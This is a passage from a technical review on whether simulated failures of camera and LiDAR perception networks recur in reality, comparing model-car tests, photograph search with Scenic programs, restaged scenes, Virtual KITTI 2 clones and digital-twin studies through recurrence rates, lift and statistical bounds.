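Staff from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described similar difficulties, saying that lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are hard to reproduce in simulation. One participant said that a neural network may also behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a vehicle's computer. A failure in a physical test could therefore come from the conversion rather than from rendering, unless the simulation also uses the converted network. These are practitioners' accounts rather than measured failure rates.

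NVIDIA, which makes driving simulation software, says that a simulated camera should accurately reproduce a real camera's images when both have the same calibration and the simulated surroundings are a digital copy of the real ones. This is the company's own standard for the images, and it doesn't measure how detectors behave on them.

### Model cars that steer by camera

Small robot cars are much cheaper to crash than full-size cars, so researchers have run hundreds of physical tests with them. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16-scale Donkey Car and a digital copy of its 11-metre indoor track. They tested three neural networks that turn camera images into steering commands. The track had no obstacles, and a run failed if the car left the road.

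The researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving, using 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They tested three networks, which made 285 combinations, and ran each combination once in simulation and once on the real track. The outcomes were equally severe in 165 combinations (58%), worse on the real track in 76 and worse in simulation in 44.

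The paper's tables allow a close estimate of the four pass/fail counts, which the paper does not give directly. About 179 combinations failed in both settings, 18 only in simulation, 27 only on the real track and 61 in neither. The tables disagree by about two combinations. The recurrence rate is therefore about 91%, and simulation found about 87% of the real failures. Because 72% of the real runs failed, the lift is only 1.3 and could not have exceeded 1.4. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.62.

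Some of this agreement comes from the design, since a strong blur makes driving difficult in either setting, just as distant cars are hard to detect in both. Agreement was weaker for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, where 27 of 45 runs failed in simulation and 38 of 45 failed on the real track.

The team also tested adversarial patterns, which are small changes to the image calculated to steer the car off course. Of 36 combinations, 32 failed in simulation, and 22 of those 32 (69%) also failed on the real track. No combination failed only on the track.

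Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to catch failures that did not appear in simulation. They measured each network's uncertainty by running the same image through it several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and recording how much the steering changed. Of the 86 corruption tests that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Repeating only the 42 high-uncertainty tests on the car would have caught 21 of those 25 failures. A simulated pass may therefore be worth checking on a real car when the network's uncertainty is high.

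The researchers trained separate networks of the same design for simulation and reality, each on images from its own setting. The study therefore does not show how a network trained on real images performs on rendered ones.

A later experiment did use one camera network throughout. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) trained a steering network on nearly 180,000 real images and tested it on another Donkey Car, this time with obstacles on the track. In an easy layout, it drove without failures in both simulation and reality. In a harder layout, with obstacles on and just after a turn, it left the road in all five simulated runs and in none of the five real ones. In an unfamiliar room, it had no failures in three simulated runs and three failures in three real ones.

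The researchers traced the cause with two hybrid tests. In one, the real car drove on the track but the network received only simulated images. The network still failed all five runs of the harder layout, so the failures could happen without errors in the simulated car's movement. In the other, the network received real camera images with rendered obstacles added, and it passed all five runs. The failures therefore came from the rest of the simulated image, or from its combination with the rendered obstacles, rather than from the obstacles alone.

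In the unfamiliar room, the real images with added obstacles again led to failures in all three runs, as in reality. The paper suggests that the simulation did not reproduce the change in surroundings.

They also tested a separate driving system that found obstacles with a LiDAR-style depth sensor. In the harder layout, it failed in four of eight real runs but in none of the eight simulated ones. When given the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight real runs, so the failures came from perception. They did not appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data was unrealistically clean.

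The table lists the counts from these physical tests. In the two rows for the 2025 study, all simulated runs of a given layout had the same outcome, so the counts do not depend on how the runs are paired.

| Test | Sensor | Both fail | Simulation only | Real only | Neither | Recurrence rate | Share found | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues, full-size car | LiDAR | 5 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 63% | 83% | 2.4 |
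| Stocco and colleagues, corrupted images | Camera | 179 | 18 | 27 | 61 | 91% | 87% | 1.3 |
| Stocco and colleagues, adversarial patterns | Camera | 22 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 69% | 100% | 1.1 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, steering network | Camera | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, obstacle-finding system | Depth sensor | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | None failed in simulation | 0% | – |

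The camera results range from 0% to 91%, and two differences between the experiments may explain much of that range. Stocco and colleagues added the same kinds of disturbance to the simulated and real images. This was also done in the earlier rover experiment, where 95% of simulated failures recurred. In the 2025 experiment, the scene itself had to cause the failure. Stocco and colleagues also used a network trained on simulated images for the simulated tests and one trained on real images for the real tests, while the 2025 network was trained only on real images.

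Searching CARLA for failures of a detector trained on photographs is closer to the 2025 experiment. But that experiment's 0% comes from only five runs of a single layout, and its network steers instead of drawing boxes. The paper also says that its simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap.

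## Real photographs matched to a failing scene

To check a simulated failure of a camera detector, engineers need real images of the failing scene but not necessarily a moving car, so they can avoid the cost of a track test like the one at GoMentum. They can search existing driving photographs for scenes that fit the same description, or rebuild the rendered scene with real objects and photograph it. Researchers have built and tested a search tool, but they have not run a detector on the photographs it finds. Researchers who worked with real objects did test neural networks, but most of these networks classified images or compared faces instead of drawing boxes around objects.

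### How the search works

Kim and colleagues designed their search for datasets such as nuScenes, a public collection of driving data that includes road maps. The search uses the labels that accompany each photograph, not the pixels. A label lists the objects around the camera car and gives each one's features, such as position, heading and class (for example, car or pedestrian). The map shows where the lanes and intersections are and which way traffic flows.

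A photograph matches a Scenic program if the program could have generated the photograph's label. The search compares only the features that appear in both the program and the label. It also allows extra objects in the photograph, so a program for two cars can match a street with two cars and a cyclist.

The paper's main example looks for a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the camera car and outside any intersection. Without its lines on weather and time of day, the program amounts to this:

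```
ego = Car on road
lead = Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10)
require not (lead in intersection)
```

Suppose a label puts the camera car at (0, 0) and another car at (0, 7), in metres, with both facing north in a northbound lane. If we measure distance between the centres of the cars, the search runs as follows:

1. It pairs each object in the program with a different object in the label. nuScenes marks the camera car, so `lead` must be the other car.
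2. It checks the camera car's position. The point (0, 0) lies on a road, so the program could have produced it.
3. It checks the camera car's heading. The default is the direction of traffic, which is north here, so the heading fits.
4. It checks the position of `lead`. The program allows any point (0, *d*) with *d* between 4 and 10, and *d* = 7 gives the position in the label.
5. It checks the heading of `lead` against the direction of traffic at (0, 7).
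6. It checks the `require` line. The point (0, 7) is outside any intersection, so the photograph matches.

If the other car were at (0, 12), no allowed value of *d* would fit, and the search would reject the pairing at step 4. If the label contained more cars, the search would then try another car as `lead`, skipping any pairing that repeats a combination already known to fail.

For each check, the search writes equations and inequalities and passes them to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy them all. The order of the checks matters because the position of `lead` depends on the camera car's position and heading. Once the search has confirmed that position and heading, it treats them as fixed numbers, which keeps the later checks small. Putting the whole program into one formula was too slow for all but toy examples.

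The solver still has to check some features together. For example, a program might place two cars relative to the same random spot on the kerb that the label does not record. The solver must then find one spot that is consistent with both cars' positions.

Taken literally, the example program puts `lead` directly in front of the camera car, so a real car at (0.5, 7) would not match. The experiment's programs allow more leeway, such as headings up to 15 degrees either side of the road's direction. The engineer who writes the program therefore decides how closely a photograph must resemble the simulated failure, and a looser program matches more photographs.

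### Five scenes in 700 photographs

Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 nuScenes images from Boston. They wrote programs for five traffic scenes and asked three people to look for the same scenes by eye. In the table, an image counts as found by the human participants only if all three chose it.

| Scene | Chosen by all three people | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, facing the camera car or side-on to it | 42 | 58 |
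| Two vehicles in an intersection, travelling at right angles to the camera car | 5 | 7 |
| Camera car driving against traffic, with another vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
| Two-lane road with two vehicles going each way | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the lane on the right | 0 | 0 |

The search found every image that all three participants had chosen, plus 20 more. Twelve of the 20 were correct matches that the participants had missed. The other eight, all in the pedestrian scene, were false matches caused by wrong labels. In one type of error, the label placed a pedestrian in the intersection when the photograph showed them on a nearby sidewalk. Overall, 61 of the 69 matches (88%) were correct.

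The search took between 7 and 40 minutes per scene, so all five scenes needed at least 68 minutes of computing. A person took about an hour to look for all five, so at this scale the search saves labour but not time.

### From photographs to video

A single photograph cannot show a failure that unfolds over time, such as a detector losing a pedestrian for a second. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the search to video in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*. Their programs also describe what each object does, such as a car following its lane until it comes within 15 metres of a stationary car, then changing lanes.

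The new search checks the opening frame with the 2021 method and then steps through the video. At each step, it computes which actions the program allows for each object and compares them with the labeled actions. If an object does something the program does not allow, the search tries a later starting point or a different pairing of objects. The user sets how long a match must last.

The nuScenes labels do not include actions such as changing lanes, so the researchers used a neural network to predict them. They tested the search on four scenarios, with five 20-second videos each. The search gave the right answer for 16 of the 20 videos, compared with 12 for GPT-4o and 9 for Claude 3.5. However, the two language models also had to identify the right objects to score a point. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

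The errors again came from labels. In one video, a car turned left, but its predicted action switched from a left turn to a right turn. The search also slows sharply as the number of objects grows. With eight objects, there can be 40,320 pairings to check, and the search reached its 10-second limit.

Neither paper runs a detector on the matched images or videos. The 2021 paper calls that step straightforward once the search has found matches, and the 2025 paper still presents it as something engineers could do next. No later study appears to have published a recurrence rate based on this kind of search.

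*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compared a traffic-cone detection network's results on real and simulated images that were not exact pairs. The images came from a real lab, a real hallway and simulated versions of both. To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched cones that appeared in similar contexts. In some comparisons, less than 20% of the green cones had overlapping contexts, so those results described only a small part of the data.

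The cone detector performed similarly in the two simulated places but very differently in the two real ones. So if a study takes its matched driving photographs from one city and its base rate from another, any gap in failure rates may be due only to the change of city.

### How much a few matches can show

Suppose a detector makes no errors on *n* matched photographs. If its true failure rate on such scenes is *p*, the probability of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%:

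*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With the 7 matches for the two-vehicle scene, the limit is about 35%, so the detector could fail on a third of such scenes and might still pass all seven. With the 58 matches for the pedestrian scene, the limit falls to about 5%, or 6% after removing the eight false matches. With two matches the limit is 78%, and with none there is no limit.

Seven photographs can still be enough to rule out a very high failure rate. If a detector failed on real photographs as often as on the narrowed traffic-island scene in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (87.2%), the chance of seven photographs in a row without a failure would be less than one in a million. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more photographs. If the base failure rate is 10% and the rate on matched scenes is 20%, a tester would need about 90 matched photographs for an 80% chance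 of showing that the rate on matched scenes is above 10%.

All these figures assume that the photographs are independent. nuScenes divides its data into 20-second clips with about 40 labelled frames each, so several matches could show the same pedestrian seconds apart. If the 58 matches showed only 20 different pedestrians, and the result depended mainly on the pedestrian, the upper limit would be closer to 14% than 5%.

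A larger dataset would yield more matches for some rare scenes. The search found the wrong-way scene twice in 700 images, so at the same rate it would need about 20,000 images to find 58 matches. Searching that many would take between 3 and 19 hours at the speeds in the 2021 test. If the search finds no matches for a scene, engineers learn that they should collect more data of that kind, but they still can't tell whether the simulated failure also occurs on real images.

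### What the labels leave out

In the 2021 test, the labels contained only position, heading and class. The original version of the example program also specifies a time between 10 p.m. and midnight, but the search ignores features that the labels lack. A photograph taken at noon would therefore count as a match.

This is a serious problem for failures that depend on appearance, as in the GTA V cut-in scene, where the most effective failure rule specified only car models and colours. A search of these labels could not use any of that rule and would return photographs of any car cutting in. Even if the detector found every car in them, it could still fail on real cars of the models and colours in the rule. Engineers would need to add model and colour to the labels before they could call the failure a false alarm.

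The search is better suited to failures that depend on geometry. Positions and headings largely determine which car hides another, so an engineer can search for partly hidden cars without knowing their colour. But the researchers removed images with more than four objects because they worried that participants would overlook objects hidden behind others. This excluded crowded streets, where cars hide one another most often. The search can handle such images in principle, but it takes longer, because three cars in a program can be matched to four labelled cars in 24 ways and to 20 labelled cars in 6,840 ways.

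Even with complete labels, the matches may not follow the same distribution as the simulated scenes. The example program draws distances evenly between 4 and 10 metres, while real drivers may usually leave 8 metres or more. A detector that fails mainly below 5 metres would then fail less often on the matches than in simulation, even if the simulated failure rate is correct at every distance. Kim and colleagues plan to account for how likely different scenes are in future work. Testers could compare rendered and real images at similar distances, or render a copy of each matched photograph, as Virtual KITTI does with real driving videos.

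For partly hidden cars, the base rate should come from photographs that do not match the failure program but show cars as distant and as hidden as those in the matches. Someone should also check the matches by eye, because a wrong position in a label can produce a false match. If the tester uses the same label as ground truth, the error can also cause a correct detection to be recorded as a miss.

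### Rebuilding rendered scenes in a real room

Restaging a failing scene with real objects lets the tester control details that labels omit. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) present a tool that searches for failures of vision models in images rendered with Blender, a 3D graphics program. To check whether the failures also occurred in real photographs, they built a virtual copy of a studio room and collected everyday objects for which they had 3D models, including a bowl, a mug, a hammer and a drill.

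The researchers rendered each object in various positions and tested ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For each object, they selected five renderings that the network classified correctly and five it misclassified, then recreated all ten in the real room. A phone app helped the photographer line up the object by laying a see-through copy of the rendering over the camera view.

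The network was right on both images or wrong on both in 85% of the pairs. Since half of the renderings were failures, this figure is the average of the recurrence rate and the share of renderings the network got right that it also got right in the photograph. The second rate can't exceed 100%, so the recurrence rate must be at least 70%.

The same design makes chance agreement 50%, whatever the failure rate on the photographs. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.70, slightly higher than the 0.62 for corrupted images in the model-car tests. The lift is between 1.5 and 2, and could not have exceeded 2 because half of the renderings were failures. The researchers did not restage a random sample of renderings, so the lift is not measured against ordinary photographs of the objects.

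This is strong evidence that a classifier's failures can recur when the real scene closely matches the rendered one. Another result from Leclerc and colleagues shows why the match matters. When they rendered objects in easy poses on a white background, the network recognised the bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for bowls in ImageNet photographs. For the mug, the figures were 13.4% and 42%. Yet the bowl and mug were among the objects for which the restaged photographs agreed best with the renderings. If both tests used the same 3D models, the low scores probably arose because that particular bowl and mug were hard to recognise, not because the rendering was at fault.

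Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and drill. The researchers suggest more precise textures might help, though they had already adjusted the textures by hand. 3D scans do not capture how shiny a surface is. With only ten pairs per object, one pair changes an object's agreement rate by 10 percentage points, so the difference between materials is tentative. The difference could still matter for driving scenes, because cars have shiny paint, metal and glass.

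Two other differences would probably lower agreement for a detector tested in a game engine. 3DB took about 15 seconds to render each image of the studio, while a game engine must draw many images per second. ResNet-18 only had to name the object, while a detector must also find it, often when it is small or partly hidden. 3DB supports detectors, but its physical test did not cover this task.

### Starting with photographs that fail

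In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied objects in unusual poses, such as a school bus turned on its side. They rendered 30 objects, including 20 vehicles, in random positions and orientations, and tested the image classifier Inception-v3 on the images. The classifier was correct on only 3.09% of the images of the median object.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) tested whether such failures exist outside simulation by working in the opposite direction to 3DB, starting from real photographs. Its supplement describes 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object. The study edited the object out of each photograph and rendered a similar 3D object in its place, in the same pose. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renderings based on photographs with unusual views, but only about 55% of those based on photographs that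 looked like typical ImageNet pictures.

Because every case began with a real failure, these figures estimate the share of real failures that simulation would find. They do not measure how many simulated failures recur on real images or how many are false alarms.

The 98.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Inception-v3 fails on about 97% of random poses, so almost any unusual rendering would have fooled it. The 55% may be stronger evidence. The network failed on only about 17% of renderings of the objects in ordinary poses, while renderings based on misclassified but ordinary-looking photographs failed about three times as often. The comparison is rough because the renderings in ordinary poses had a plain background and the others had backgrounds from real photographs.

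The supplement also compares 56 pairs of photographs and matching renderings that the researchers had not selected for failure. The network gave the same top label to both images in 40 of the 56 pairs (71%, 95% confidence interval about 58% to 83%). This figure does not measure whether the labels were correct. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including similar ones such as minivan and beach wagon, so a different label may reflect only a small difference in the network's output.

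The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. Inception-v3 misclassified some of the frames, which shows that pose failures occur with real objects. But the researchers picked out the misclassified frames, so the videos do not give a failure rate.

The study also tested an object detector, YOLOv3, trained on COCO photographs. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with 19% of those that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence. These figures cover 13 objects that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary poses. The number of images it labelled correctly, out of 1,350 per object, ranged from 4 for the school bus to 943 for the jeans, for which "person" counted as correct. All of these images were renderings, so the 75.5% measures transfer from one network to another, not from simulation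 to reality. The test also checked only the labels, not whether the boxes were in the right place.

### A known weakness in face recognition

Another way to test a simulator is to give a network a known weakness and see whether simulation reveals it. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) did this for face verification, the task of deciding whether two pictures show the same person.

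They trained one network on about 491,000 real photographs, a second without the faces turned far to one side (side A), and a third without the faces turned far to the opposite side (side B). They then gave each network pairs of rendered images of the same artificial person, one facing the camera and one turned away, and recorded the network's similarity score for the two faces. The table shows how far the average scores of the second and third networks, across 25 artificial people, fell below the first network's.

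| Faces missing from the training data | Drop for full profile, side A | Drop for full profile, side B |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Side B | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Both networks did worst on the side that was missing from their training data, so the rendered faces revealed a weakness that came from real photographs. However, the network trained without side A also lost 0.10 on side B, even though it had seen plenty of photographs from that side. The network may have become worse at recognising those faces, or the rendering may have exaggerated the problem. The researchers did not test the networks on matching photographs, so we can't tell which. They also inferred the weakness on the missing side from the gap in the training data instead of measuring it on real profile faces.

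Like the 150 photographs of misclassified objects, this experiment starts with a real weakness and tests whether simulation finds it. It provides little evidence about false alarms, which matter most when engineers search for unknown failures. Ruiz and colleagues also ran such a search. One network was 99% accurate on randomly generated faces and 99.1% accurate on a standard set of real photographs, but a guided search for difficult faces found a failure in 64 of 100 runs.

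The researchers did not check the 64 failures on photographs, and they call this kind of check the most challenging part of the research. Faces vary in so many ways that it is almost impossible to find a real one that closely matches a simulated one. Head angle is easier to match because it takes only a few numbers to describe. Likewise, in driving scenes, a search can match a few positions and headings much more easily than every texture, reflection and shadow.

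### Photographs at matched levels of difficulty

If an exact copy of the scene is impractical, researchers can vary one condition in both simulation and reality and check whether performance changes the same way. *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (2024) did this with household objects. Its synthetic images vary five conditions: how far open an object is, the lighting, how much of the object is visible, the zoom and the camera's vertical angle.

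The researchers took 430 real photographs of 15 to 22 objects, using five levels of each condition, such as a microwave closed, a quarter open, half open, three-quarters open and fully open. According to the paper, the performance of leading vision models varied on these photographs as it did in simulation. Its example failures come from Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever object a text prompt names, so this work is more relevant to detectors than the tests of classifiers and face recognition are.

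The result supports the claim that similar conditions are difficult in both simulated and real images. It doesn't show that a detector misses the same objects in both, because the real objects only resembled the simulated ones. If the 430 photographs were spread evenly over five conditions and five levels, each combination would have about 17. If a detector failed on 9 of 17, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would run from about 28% to 77%, so only large changes would be detectable at any one level.

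Editing photographs takes less effort but gives less control. The pasted-car test in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* used 600 frames with six backgrounds. The researchers could control how much of the car was hidden, but not its viewing angle or other properties. They turned to synthetic images because they knew of no real dataset that offered such control.

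Engineers could adapt the 3DB procedure to car detectors without a test track. They could arrange two cars in a car park to match rendered scenes and photograph them from the same camera positions. They could restage scenes in which the detector missed a car, scenes in which it found both, and a random sample to provide the base rate. This would test the same detector on nearly the same objects, but only for the few car models and lighting conditions available that day.

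## Cloned scenes compared image by image

Researchers can also start with a real recording, build a synthetic copy of it and run the same network on both. If the copy is accurate, every rendered car has a known counterpart in a photograph. They could then fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table for thousands of cars without staging anything. Several groups have the images to do this, but most have published averages, correlations or counts of disagreements instead.

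### Virtual KITTI and its real originals

KITTI is a public collection of driving videos recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. In 2016, Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five of the videos in the game engine Unity and called the result Virtual KITTI. According to Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues in *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Gaidon's team calibrated the virtual scenes with real-world data, and Unity produced the labels automatically. In each clone, the virtual camera follows the path of the real one frame by frame. Virtual KITTI also includes the same scenes in other weather and lighting, but KITTI has no matching photographs for those versions.

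Gaidon and colleagues used the clones to test multi-object trackers, which link detections from frame to frame so that each car keeps one identity. Trackers trained on real data scored similarly on the real and virtual videos. Virtual KITTI 2, released in 2020, has more realistic graphics, and the gap in tracking scores remained small. But these scores cover whole videos, so they don't show whether the same individual errors occurred in both versions.

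Fokkinga and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran a small and a large version of the YOLOv8 object detector on Virtual KITTI 2. Their design suits the question well because both versions were trained only on COCO photographs. A detection counted if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.25, a lenient threshold. The table shows the results for the large version.

| Scene | Average precision, real | Average precision, clone | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, clone |
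|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | 345 of 2,898 (12%) | 1,681 of 5,327 (32%) |
| 02, urban road and busy intersection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 403 of 1,226 (33%) | 473 of 1,417 (33%) |
| 06, mostly stationary camera at an intersection | 0.63 | 0.66 | 163 of 762 (21%) | 147 of 747 (20%) |
| 18, forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 114 of 1,413 (8%) | 89 of 1,413 (6%) |
| 20, highway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1,350 of 6,404 (21%) | 2,774 of 8,535 (33%) |

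Fokkinga and colleagues did not match the misses vehicle by vehicle, but the totals still limit the recurrence rate. If the detector misses *R* vehicles in the real video and *S* in the clone, it can miss no more than the smaller of the two numbers in both:

recurrence rate ≤ min(*R*, *S*) / *S*

At most 21% of the simulated misses in scene 01 and 49% of those in scene 20 could recur on the real images. In scenes 06 and 18, every simulated miss could recur, but the clones would reveal at most 90% of the real misses in scene 06 and 78% in scene 18.

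The low limits for scenes 01 and 20 may be due more to labels than to rendering. Unity labels every vehicle in view, while KITTI's human annotators left out many that were heavily hidden. Fokkinga and colleagues removed boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but the clone of scene 01 still has 2,429 more labels than the real video. It also has 1,336 more misses, and vehicles that only Unity labelled could account for all of them. In an example frame from this scene, most of the vehicles missed in the clone were barely visible even to a person. In the matching photograph, several detections counted as false were real cars without labels. The extra misses in the clone can't be called false alarms, because nobody has checked whether the detector also misses the same vehicles in the photographs.

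Some real vehicles are also missing from the clones. Scene 18 has 1,413 labels in each version, but one frame of the clone shows three cars where the photograph shows at least five. The virtual camera also appears to point slightly higher than the real one. Before calculating a recurrence rate from Virtual KITTI 2, researchers would have to match the vehicles and exclude those that appear or are labeled in only one version.

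The results offer some support for the broader claim that the same kinds of scene are hard in both domains. Both detectors did best on the forest road and worst in scene 02, whether the images were real or rendered, but the ranking of the other three scenes differed between the two. Paired tests found a significant difference in average precision in eight of the ten scene-detector combinations, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same cars, so the tests overstate the independent evidence.

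### A rebuilt intersection at night

The TNO team also rebuilt an intersection in Eindhoven in Unity. They scattered cars and trucks at random along the lanes instead of copying the recorded traffic, so this comparison covers conditions rather than individual vehicles. These are the results for the large detector:

| Condition | Average precision, real | Average precision, simulated | Share missed, real | Share missed, simulated |
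|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 | 18% | 20% |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 16% | 20% |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 | 22% | 37% |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 35% | 33% |

In simulation, darkness alone made the detector much worse, and adding rain made little further difference. In the real images, performance barely changed on a dry night but fell sharply on a rainy one. Engineers who saw only the simulated results would have blamed darkness and might have collected the wrong training data. However, the real figures for each condition come from 60 frames of a single 15-minute video, so the traffic on one evening could explain some of the difference.

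The detector made one unusual type of mistake in both sets, often labelling vehicles in the top corners of the image as airplanes. The paper does not report how frequent this mistake was in either set.

### Correlating the scores of paired images

An average for each video doesn't show how a network did on each image. Rosenzweig and colleagues therefore compared scores on each pair of real and synthetic images, using a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They took the label maps of 500 street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and used a generative model, vid2vid, to create a new image from each map. Both the network and vid2vid were trained on Cityscapes, so the synthetic images probably suited the network better than game-engine images would have.

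For each image, they calculated the IoU between the predicted and true pixels of a class. If *xᵢ* is the score on real image *i* and *yᵢ* is the score on its synthetic copy, the correlation is:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)(*yᵢ* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − x̄)² · Σ(*yᵢ* − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two average scores. The correlation was about 0.7 for both cars and people, so the score on one version accounted for roughly half the variation in the score on the other. For the average over all classes, the correlation was only 0.40, and it was 0.46 on a second set of about 15,000 images labeled by other neural networks rather than people.

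Even a perfect correlation would not show that failures recur. Suppose three cars have IoUs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 in the photographs, and each scores 0.3 lower in the synthetic copies, so the correlation is 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the network fails on two of the copies but on none of the photographs, so the recurrence rate is zero. The correlation can also be high because small or distant objects are hard to detect in both versions, which can inflate the lift too.

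Rosenzweig and colleagues then trained a rule-based classifier to label input images as real or synthetic from the network's output alone. It used 35 measurements of each predicted region, such as its size and the network's uncertainty along its edge. The classifier separated the two sets easily and, on average, did even better when given only regions that the network had got completely wrong. The errors on synthetic images therefore look different from those on real images, despite the correlation of 0.7. Failures could still recur, because the network could miss the same car in both images but be more uncertain in one of them.

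### Measuring the difference for each object

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compare individual objects. They pair each real object with its synthetic copy, find the predicted box that best overlaps each one and average the differences in IoU over all *n* pairs:

IPD = (1/*n*) Σ |IoU(real object *i*) − IoU(synthetic object *i*)|

Chen and Negrut tested a YOLOv5 detector on rocks in photographs of artificial lunar terrain and in two sets of synthetic copies, each made with a different reflectance model (a formula for how a surface scatters light). An IPD of 0 means that the detector's boxes fit equally well in both versions. For a detector trained on the photographs, the IPD was 0.23 with the Principled model and 0.32 with the Hapke model, so the Principled images were the better substitute for the photographs when testing this detector.

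An IPD of 0.23 can describe very different results. If every rock's IoU fell from 0.90 in the photograph to 0.67 in the copy, the detector would still find all the rocks at a threshold of 0.5. The IPD would also be 0.23 if 77% of the rocks had identical scores and the detector found the other 23% perfectly in one version but not at all in the other. The IPD also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the detector failed only on the copy or only on the photograph.

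The pairing can leave out informative cases. In the photographs, a wall's shadow hid some rocks that were visible in the synthetic images. A detector could find such a rock in simulation and miss it in reality, but the rock does not count towards the IPD because it has no labelled counterpart.

The IPD between photographs and their synthetic copies was higher for detectors trained on synthetic images. A detector trained on Principled images had an IPD of 0.38 between the photographs and the Principled copies, compared with 0.23 for the detector trained on photographs. The corresponding figures for Hapke were 0.46 and 0.32. The two detectors trained on synthetic images responded almost identically to the two kinds of synthetic image, with IPDs of 0.05 and 0.03. Similar results from two renderers are therefore weak evidence that a result will hold on photographs, at least for detectors trained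 on rendered images.

### How much do real images differ from each other?

The correlation and the IPD are hard to interpret without knowing how much a detector's results vary between two sets of real images. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* provides this baseline for its traffic-cone detectors. The researchers drove a small vehicle past cones in a lab, recorded its path and moved a virtual camera along the same path in a simulated lab. They divided the real and simulated images into three sets of 100 each, with about 1,400 cones per set, and compared every pair of sets.

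A detector trained on real images gave nearly the same results on real and simulated sets, and from one real set to another. A detector trained on simulated images gave similar results across the simulated sets but very different results on the real ones. These findings agree with the lunar results and are encouraging for engineers who use simulation to test detectors trained on real images. However, the detectors were trained on images of the same lab, and small cones on an indoor floor are much simpler than traffic.

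The study compares groups of similar cones using the Wasserstein distance. When two groups have the same number of scores, this distance has a simple form. Sort each group's IoUs from lowest to highest, then average the differences between scores of the same rank:

*W*₁ = (1/*n*) Σ |*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *y*₍ᵢ₎|

*W*₁ has the same formula as the IPD, except that sorting discards each object's identity. It can therefore be zero even if the detector misses one cone in the real set and a different one in the simulated set.

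The researchers had a good reason not to compare scores pair by pair. They made simulated datasets that differed only in small random changes to the camera's pose, typically about 1 centimetre and 1 degree. The scores of individual cones still changed, and the average difference between pairs was larger than the Wasserstein distance. Part of that gap arises because sorting the scores before pairing them cannot increase the average difference. But the test also shows that tiny changes in viewpoint affect a detector's results even when the renderer is the same.

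A recurrence rate needs a similar baseline. Suppose a tester photographs the same street twice from positions a centimetre apart, and the detector misses only 80% of the cars in the second photograph that it missed in the first. A recurrence rate of 75% from a rendered copy would then be close to the highest that could be expected. Neighbouring frames of KITTI's videos could provide a rough version of this baseline without new data, although the camera often moves much further than a centimetre between frames.

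### City districts rebuilt as digital twins

In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives on a larger scale, using a simulator with detailed models of the roads and buildings in two South Korean urban districts. The simulator comes from MORAI, the company where several of the researchers worked.

To copy a recorded drive, they placed the camera car using its satellite positioning data. They then replaced each real car, bus or truck with the model from the simulator's library that best matched its size and appearance, and estimated where the sensors sat on the vehicle. After all the corrections, the corners of a simulated vehicle's 3D box were on average 0.57 metres from those of the real vehicle's box. When projected onto the image, the two boxes had an average IoU of 60%.

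They trained three 3D detectors on real images from these districts, then tested them on other real drives and on the rendered copies:

| Detector | mAP on real frames | mAP on rendered copies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 47.5% |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 57.6% |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 51.4% |

The detectors tested by Lim and colleagues lost about half their accuracy on the cloned scenes. In the TNO study, the large YOLOv8 detector kept at least 84% of its average precision in every cloned scene. The two results are hard to compare because the TNO study accepted any 2D box with an IoU of at least 0.25, while Lim and colleagues required the correct 3D position.

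Detections on the rendered images were also scored against the labels of the real recording. If the simulator placed a car half a metre too far away and the detector located the rendered car perfectly, the score could still fall. The result of 47.5% to 57.6% therefore reflects errors in the reconstruction as well as the detector's response to rendered images.

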